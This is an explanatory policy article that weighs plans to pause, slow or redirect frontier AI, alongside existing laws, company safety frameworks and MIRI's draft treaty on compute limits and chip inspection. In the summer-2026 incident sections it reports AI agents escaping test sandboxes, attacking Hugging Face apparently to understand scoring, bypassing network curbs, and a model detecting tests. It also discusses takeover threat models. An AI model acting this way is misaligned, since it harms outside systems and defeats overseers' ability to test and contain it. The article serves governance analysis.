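# Alternatives to unchecked AI development: pause, slowdown and redirection plans, and how to judge them

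## The parts of an alternative plan, and the tests it must pass

Proposals to pause, slow or redirect artificial intelligence would limit the most capable AI systems until people know how to keep them safe. Most concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Such models could lead to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. The proposals range from open letters and company pledges to a treaty that would halt development worldwide. Advocates present them as alternatives to "unchecked" development. Whether a plan deserves support depends on what "unchecked" describes and on whether people would be safer with the plan than without it.

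### What "unchecked" development means

Part of the complaint is about competition. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described the status quo as "a handful of unencumbered tech companies in an outright race" for customers and investors. Karpf was attacking Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but Amodei (2026) agreed on this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make the dangers more acute. Choe, in *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM*, quoted Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, as saying that some colleagues feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

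The word "unchecked" also refers to a lack of authority over developers. Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, would make it illegal to take a dangerous step in AI development until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He notes that this is vastly more than AI companies currently have to do, and that no international body has the role that a government has within its own country. In the United States, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. This screening happens after training, so it gives nobody the power to stop a training run. "Unchecked" is still an exaggeration if taken literally, because some laws already bind frontier developers.

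Lately the word has also come to refer to AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call the end point of this process recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI develops a more capable one and speeds up the next. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported Amodei's view that it "is starting to happen across the industry" and could, if left unchecked, outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

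AI is clearly taking over research tasks, but whether this has already made progress faster is disputed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, cites a research project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. The same analysis reports that independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in general capabilities as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own benchmarking put its newest models on a higher trend line.

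### The harms at issue

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes its extreme form, an AI takeover, in which the systems decide what happens on Earth and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Nothing like that has occurred, but in July 2026, as the Institute for Progress recounts, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

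Misuse is harm that people do with AI, for example by planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen. It is most worrying where attackers get a new capability before anyone has a countermeasure.

Power could become concentrated if one company kept its best models for internal use and pulled far ahead of everyone else in wealth, hacking or persuasion. The Institute for Progress calls this speculative. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and, as TVW reported, sees "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. His concern also applies to plans for restraint, since some ways of limiting AI would concentrate control of it.

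### The pause that did not happen

The best-known request for restraint is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

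No general pause followed, as MIT Technology Review's *six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that AI development was still moving fast, though it credited the letter with making it respectable to voice deep fears about AI. The organisers conceded after a year that the pause had not happened, but pointed to political momentum. In the autumn of 2026, Nautilus wrote that the governments of the United States and China had refused to slow AI through regulation.

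This history is weaker evidence than either side tends to assume. It shows that a public appeal did not bring about a pause. Because nobody adopted the pause, it doesn't show whether one would have held or whether six months would have made anyone safer.

### Seven parts of a plan

A plan for restraint has to settle seven matters, and readers can compare very different proposals by checking how each one handles them. The 2023 letter is a convenient example because it is short and leaves several unsettled.

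| Part | What the plan must settle | The 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted activity | What developers must stop or limit | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" |
| Parties bound | Who must comply | All AI labs, and "all key actors" |
| Trigger | Which event or measurement brings the restriction into force | None; the pause was to begin immediately |
| Verification | How one party checks that another complies | "Public and verifiable", without a method |
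| Enforcement | What follows if a party refuses or cheats | A government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly |
| Permitted work | What may continue | AI development in general, including work to make existing systems safer and more accurate |
| Exit condition | What someone must show before the restriction ends | A minimum of six months; new safety protocols, but no rule tying the end of the pause to them |

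These choices constrain one another. How easily a plan can be verified, for example, depends heavily on which activity it restricts. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author of a plan for a ten-year stop on training, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably needed four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Work on that scale is hard to hide. Improving algorithms takes far less visible equipment, and Carlsmith regards the difficulty of monitoring this work as one of the largest uncertainties about international restraint. A ban on large training runs is therefore easier to check than a ban on research, but it leaves more of the problem unaddressed.

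A plan's rules on permitted work can also conflict with its exit condition. If the plan forbids experiments on advanced systems, researchers may never produce the evidence that would justify ending it, but if it allows them, safety research may itself make AI more capable. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. Carlsmith warns against such very high absolute standards. He argues that delay has its own downsides, and that the decision to continue should weigh what another year of waiting would gain. He would rather require a new safety test before each new level of capability than have one long pause followed by a return to the race.

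The choice of parties matters just as much. A company can slow down alone, and if it has a lead, it can use that lead for safety work without falling behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and it can last only as long as the lead does. Longer restraint requires other developers to join, which requires verification and some way to deal with those who refuse.

### Pause, slowdown, redirection

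These parts distinguish the main families of plan. A pause, or halt, stops the development of more capable models for a set time or until an exit condition is met. It need not shut down existing models. Fithian's plan would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years but still allow inference, the running of finished models.

A slowdown, also called pacing, lets developers continue at a reduced rate. Verification is harder to specify for a slowdown than for a pause, because an inspector has to measure how fast a developer is moving rather than look for a forbidden training run. The difference between slowing and pausing also matters politically. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued in the same passage for slowing down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI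 development* summarised one of his steps as limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", set by companies in democratic countries.

Even a plan for "pacing" AI development can slow it less than the name suggests. In the version that the Institute for Progress recommends, experts set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Developers who cross one are given incentives to move computing power and staff towards safety research, protection against AI-enabled harm, or wider use of existing AI. The institute accepts that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The plan would slow progress only relative to the pace that fully automated research might otherwise reach.

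A redirection plan restricts some kinds of AI and lets others advance, and it depends mostly on the permitted work. Carlsmith describes a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, to build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Aguirre hopes these tools can provide much of what people wanted from the more dangerous systems. Carlsmith likes the idea of steering but expects greater losses from it than Aguirre does.

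### Risk reduction and risk shifting

A plan reduces risk if total risk is lower with it than under the baseline, which is what would most probably happen without the plan, including laws and company practices already in force. The total has to cover every serious kind of harm over a stated period, so a fall in one danger during the first two years is not enough.

Advocates can easily compare their plan with the wrong baseline. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he does not expect them to do that. He hopes the actual probability is much lower, though he thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Advocates who use the coin flip as their baseline therefore credit their plan with precautions that others would have taken anyway. Christiano also stresses that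 such figures are subjective opinions, not based on a quantitative model or a record of similar events. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence with present methods, told TVW that the median view in a survey of AI researchers was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". This estimate covers a different event from Christiano's, and neither is a baseline for judging a particular plan.

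Risk shifting occurs when a fall in one risk comes with a rise somewhere else. It takes three forms:

- In time: the danger returns later, perhaps suddenly, because chips, algorithms or knowledge accumulated during the restriction (an overhang).
- To other actors: restricted work moves to people, firms or countries outside the plan (leakage), or a party abandons the plan to get ahead (breakout).
- Into another kind of harm: for instance, a body strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere also becomes strong enough to abuse that power.

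Some shifting is tolerable, and delaying the danger may even be the purpose. Amodei, as quoted by The Indian Express, believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time to improve alignment, the fit between an AI system's behaviour and human intentions. On that argument, delay helps because people would be better prepared when the danger arrives, and it gains little but time if nobody prepares.

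### A break-even calculation

The comparison should include the chance that the plan fails from the start. To use purely illustrative numbers, suppose the baseline risk of catastrophe is 20% and a plan would cut it to 10% if it held. If governments adopted the plan and it then failed, the risk would be 25%, because the more careful developers would have fallen behind the less careful ones.

Let p be the chance that the plan holds once adopted. The expected risk is 10% × p + 25% × (1 − p), so adoption reduces risk only if this is less than 20%, which requires p to be greater than one in three. At a 50% chance of holding, the expected risk is 17.5% and adoption is the better choice, but at a 20% chance it is 22% and the world would be safer without the plan.

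In general, with B for the baseline risk, H for the risk if the plan holds and F for the risk if it fails, p must exceed (F − B) / (F − H), so long as failure is worse than the baseline and success is better. This makes it possible to see which disagreements matter:

- If a failed plan would raise the risk to 40%, the chance of holding must exceed two in three.
- If failure would leave the risk at 20%, where it began, any chance of success is enough.
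- If the true baseline is 15%, the threshold again rises to two in three, although the plan itself has not changed.
- If enforcement adds three percentage points of some other catastrophe whether or not the plan holds, the threshold rises from 33% to about 53%.

People who agree about the danger of superintelligence can thus disagree about a treaty, because they expect different consequences if it fails. The calculation is crude, since a ten-year plan that held for only four years might still have been worthwhile. It also leaves out the benefits lost to delay. Anyone who claims that restraint saves lives has to count the patients whom a delayed treatment would have saved.

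### Five published criteria

The Institute for Progress has published a set of tests that takes some of these costs into account. It wrote them in response to a letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The institute found the case for concern plausible but uncertain, and proposed that near-term policies should:

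1. target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

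The fourth criterion guards against shifting risk to less careful actors, and the fifth against shifting it from loss of control to concentrated power. None of the five explicitly covers overhang, so a policy could meet them all and still allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities later. The third suits the institute's purpose in writing the list, which was to choose preparatory measures such as transparency rules and verification research. A treaty or a ten-year halt would have trouble meeting it, because the downsides would be large if the danger turned out to be small. Supporters of those plans would answer that precautions with small downsides are not enough if the danger is as great as they believe, and the criteria cannot settle that dispute without an estimate of the baseline.

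## The governance that already exists, and what it can stop

As of December 2026, frontier developers are covered by the European Union's AI Act, a few US state laws, a voluntary agreement with the White House and their own safety rules. The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI risks. All of this is the baseline, so a new plan should get credit only for what it would add.

A regulator could intervene when a developer trains a model, uses it internally, or releases it to customers, but existing rules focus mainly on release.

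| Instrument | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty | What officials can stop with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Documentation; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Release within the EU; no clear power over training or internal use |
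| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | Nothing directly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Nothing directly |
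| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | None | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Talks and warnings about incidents | None | Nothing |
| Company safety frameworks | The company that wrote each one | Tests and safeguards at set levels of capability | None, except where a law requires the company to follow its framework | Nothing, though the company itself can stop all three activities |

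### The European Union

The AI Act is the only one of these instruments that lets officials take a frontier model off a market. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and imposes extra duties on models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties date from August 2025. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the developers, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

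The European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act in escalating steps. *Article 91* lets it request documents and information from a developer. *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, *Article 93* lets the Commission ask the developer to take measures to reduce that risk. The same article lets it ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

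Under the Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which may be before training ends, but they need no licence or approval to continue. A recall would apply only within the EU, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it in its own research.

### American states and the White House

The main state measures are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally, so the law applies to models before release. The state can read these summaries, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a company to stop. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2%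 of yearly revenue for the smallest company under these duties.

New York came closer to being able to block a model's release. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed this ban and brought the law, the RAISE Act, close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although WXXI News (2026) reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* that developers had to register from November.

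Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, though President Donald Trump called it "morally binding". An external auditor might still discover a problem that a company had missed or played down, but the company would decide whether to stop.

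Stronger federal legislation looks unlikely for now. Some members of Congress want a pause, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted Trump as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House then announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as upcoming. Neither government appears to have announced by 4 December that it took place.

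The agenda for the US-China AI talks was modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A quick warning could limit the damage from an escaped AI system, but it would not prevent either country from building one. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes this.

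US export controls come closer to limiting training, because a developer cannot train a frontier model without enough chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These controls do not slow American developers, and Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models.

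### Company safety frameworks

A company can stop its own training, internal use and releases at any time. Its safety framework typically sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before a model reaches each one. Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that this arrangement is weak because each company sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the rules at will.

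Competition has already led two companies to loosen their rules. In 2025, as Rodriguez recounts, OpenAI said in its framework that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, removing its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic might still use a lead to slow down for safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead, but its policy no longer commits it to restraint in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

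SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force. Because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, California could in principle fine a company that promised to pause and then didn't. But the law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company can withdraw a commitment before breaking it. The law may also discourage firm promises, since vague ones are harder to violate.

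Companies also decide how much access to give some outside testers. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "employee-like access". The same month, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

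### The summer of 2026 as a test

The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, grew out of a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that an agent (an AI system that takes actions itself to carry out tasks) used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and that agents then got into Hugging Face's production systems.

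METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked.

Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A duty on developers to report such incidents would have achieved nothing in the week after the attack ended, because OpenAI did not know it had an incident to report.

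Anthropic later reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet.

#### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

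OpenAI had another incident within a month of restarting its large run. On 20 September, an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a much wider pause covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

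These pauses were sacrifices in a competitive market, and they are evidence that companies will sometimes stop voluntarily. They also show the limits of voluntary pauses, because OpenAI chose the trigger, scope, length and exit condition. In August, nobody outside the company had to agree that it was safe to resume, and the September incident suggests that its judgement needed an independent check.

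The release of Astra raises the same concern. According to Rodriguez, the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. She reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

#### What the law compelled

No law forced either company to pause, and the AI Office did not have its enforcement powers when the breach occurred. The AI Act did require incident reports, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in November that the companies had filed them. But she told journalists that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not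 know what their agents are doing. On 6 November, her officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

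Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes a broader theory that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the Act applies only after an escape, the AI Office can punish a developer for the damage but cannot make it improve its test environment beforehand. The broader reading would also cover the developer's precautions, so officials could act on weak containment before an escape. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies by January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

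California's reporting duty may not cover the Hugging Face breach either, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach caused no known injuries and far less damage than that. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test of that behaviour. OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether this provision applies.

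### The case for building on what exists

Lawmakers could close several of these gaps without a new international system, for example by widening the definition of a reportable incident or making clear that the AI Act covers containment during testing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broader case for such measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while remaining under human control.

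Their argument starts from the difference between inventing a capability and putting it to use. A new model may appear suddenly, but hospitals, banks and factories have to reorganise their work before they can rely on it, and they adopt new tools most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This gives people time to find problems and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that operators can control a model that isn't perfectly trustworthy by restricting what it has access to, monitoring its actions and building in automatic cut-offs.

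They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to tell a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check the message and its source for signs of fraud.

For these reasons they prefer building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to restricting who may build or obtain powerful models. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as training a given capability gets cheaper, and they leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one failure or abuse affects everyone. Resilience measures include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, better software security and more technical expertise in government. SB 53 and the AI Act already contain some of these.

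Some of what happened over the summer supports them. Hardwareluxx reported that Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems through weak passwords and entry points that required no login. Ordinary security measures would have kept the models out. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents and found no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets. The incidents taught people a good deal about the danger of escaping agents and did fairly little harm.

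However, resilience may not be enough if progress is too fast for defences to keep up or if a failure leaves no chance to recover. Hospitals and banks may take years to adopt a model, but an AI company can use it for research as soon as training ends. If AI then speeds up the development of its successors, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research also has bottlenecks, such as slow and expensive experiments. As of August, Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in general capabilities, which is consistent with their view but cannot rule out a later change.

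Recovery is the harder problem. Hugging Face could investigate the attack because the agents left a trail and, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to take lasting control. A more capable system with that aim might hide its actions or disable the people investigating it. Society can learn from small failures only if they come before the first irreversible one, and nobody has shown that they will.

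Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if their forecast is wrong. Existing instruments have a gap by that standard, because none clearly allows an official to order a developer to suspend training or internal use after a serious loss of control. Such an emergency power would be in tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restriction, and a government could abuse it. But it would place little burden on developers in years without such an incident, and after one, the company whose agents had escaped would no longer be the one to decide whether to resume.

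## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence but did not explain how one would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has tried to explain this by writing a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could keep building specialised ones for fields such as medicine. A 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues repeats the argument but leaves out the treaty text.

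### Why MIRI wants a worldwide halt

Scher and colleagues believe that developers will not know how to align a superintelligence by the time they can build one. Training automatically sets billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or edit the numbers by hand to improve its goals. Despite developers' efforts to prevent this, users can trick current models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie. Harder problems will probably appear only once systems are more capable, when people may be unable to recover from a mistake.

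The treaty's proponents argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good argument for accepting large sacrifices, but it doesn't show that the treaty would reduce the risk enough to justify them.

They think restraint by a few countries would not last. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China paused too, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Waiting for clearer signs of danger is also risky, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

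They also do not expect better defences to be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may stay cheap to carry out and very hard to stop.

A more promising alternative is a short pause during which AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. But they concede that the approach might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, and that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. So they argue only that partial measures are an unacceptable gamble, which is a weaker claim than saying they would fail.

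### What developers could still train

An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus. The United States and China would be its only members at first, so either could block any decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

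The main limits apply to the total number of operations in a training run:

| Training run | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Medium | 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Large | Above 10²⁴ | Illegal, unless the technical body exempts a use it considers safe |
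| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ | Illegal |

Suppose a company wants to train a new model for five days on 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power. Under the draft's assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 1,000 chips perform about 10¹⁸ per second, or 4.3 × 10²³ in five days. The company could go ahead if the inspectors approved. If the run continued, it would pass 10²⁴ operations on the twelfth day and become illegal. If the company instead used the chips to improve a model built before the treaty, it would reach the lower limit of 10²³ in about 28 hours.

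The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶. Fithian's estimate of the chips and time used to train GPT-6 Astra implies roughly 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit, even if the chips were no faster than H100s.

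One objection is that the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. A large weather-forecasting model might be harmless, while a smaller model that uses better methods might be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they chose a low threshold to leave a margin for error. The technical body could exempt harmless projects, such as medical or self-driving systems, and test medium-sized models to see whether the thresholds should be lowered. These corrections are reasonable, but they would give a small group of officials wide discretion over which AI projects go ahead.

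The approval rule for medium-sized runs would let either the American or the Chinese inspectors withhold permission, and the draft does not limit their reasons. Each government could therefore use the rule to hold back the other's companies, or those of a third country.

### Finding and registering the chips

Limits on training are hard to enforce if governments do not know where the chips are. The draft requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The owners of larger clusters could keep their chips but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

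Scher and colleagues chose this cut-off because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. That reasoning does not work for the limit on improving older models, which is 10²³ operations, because an unregistered set of 16 chips could reach it in about 73 days. Such a small cluster has too little memory to retrain the largest models easily, but some capable models that anyone can download are much smaller.

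Larger clusters would break the main limit faster, but they are also easier to find:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have found such clusters | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Difficult below this size |
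| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

Satellites can spot the largest data centres by their size, heat and power lines. For smaller clusters, officials would depend more on sales records, inspections, informants and black-market investigations. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

The greatest weakness is in the middle of this range. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in less than two weeks and, according to the draft itself, might go undetected. The deadlines also conflict, since the treaty text gives countries 120 days to locate and register every covered cluster, while the timetable above allows two years for the smallest.

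New chips would be easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy any, which would give them a reason to join. China's growing domestic chip industry makes tracking harder, but the treaty would cover that industry and open it to inspection.

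### Checking what the chips are doing

Once a data centre was registered, inspectors would need to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. They could watch the site through tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could prevent large training runs while letting existing models operate. If inspectors could not confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off.

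Chips might eventually report their own activity, or designers might build chips that cannot train models at all. Scher and colleagues expect secure reporting technology to take another two to five years. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that governments could begin with physical inspections. He acknowledged that inspections would be more disruptive, because inspectors with simple tools cannot distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses as finely.

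The draft treats running existing models as fairly safe, based on a judgement in August 2025 that those models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence research. That judgement looks doubtful after the later experiment in which Anthropic's models outperformed two human researchers on an AI safety problem. If models can do useful research, inspectors must check what people ask them to do as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues do not know how hard that would be.

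### Why the treaty also bans research

Controls on chips would weaken as researchers found ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹. That is below the threshold for monitoring, and 16 H100 chips could train the model in three days.

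Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2. Another breakthrough of that size, or an entirely different kind of AI that needed few specialised chips, could undermine the treaty with little warning.

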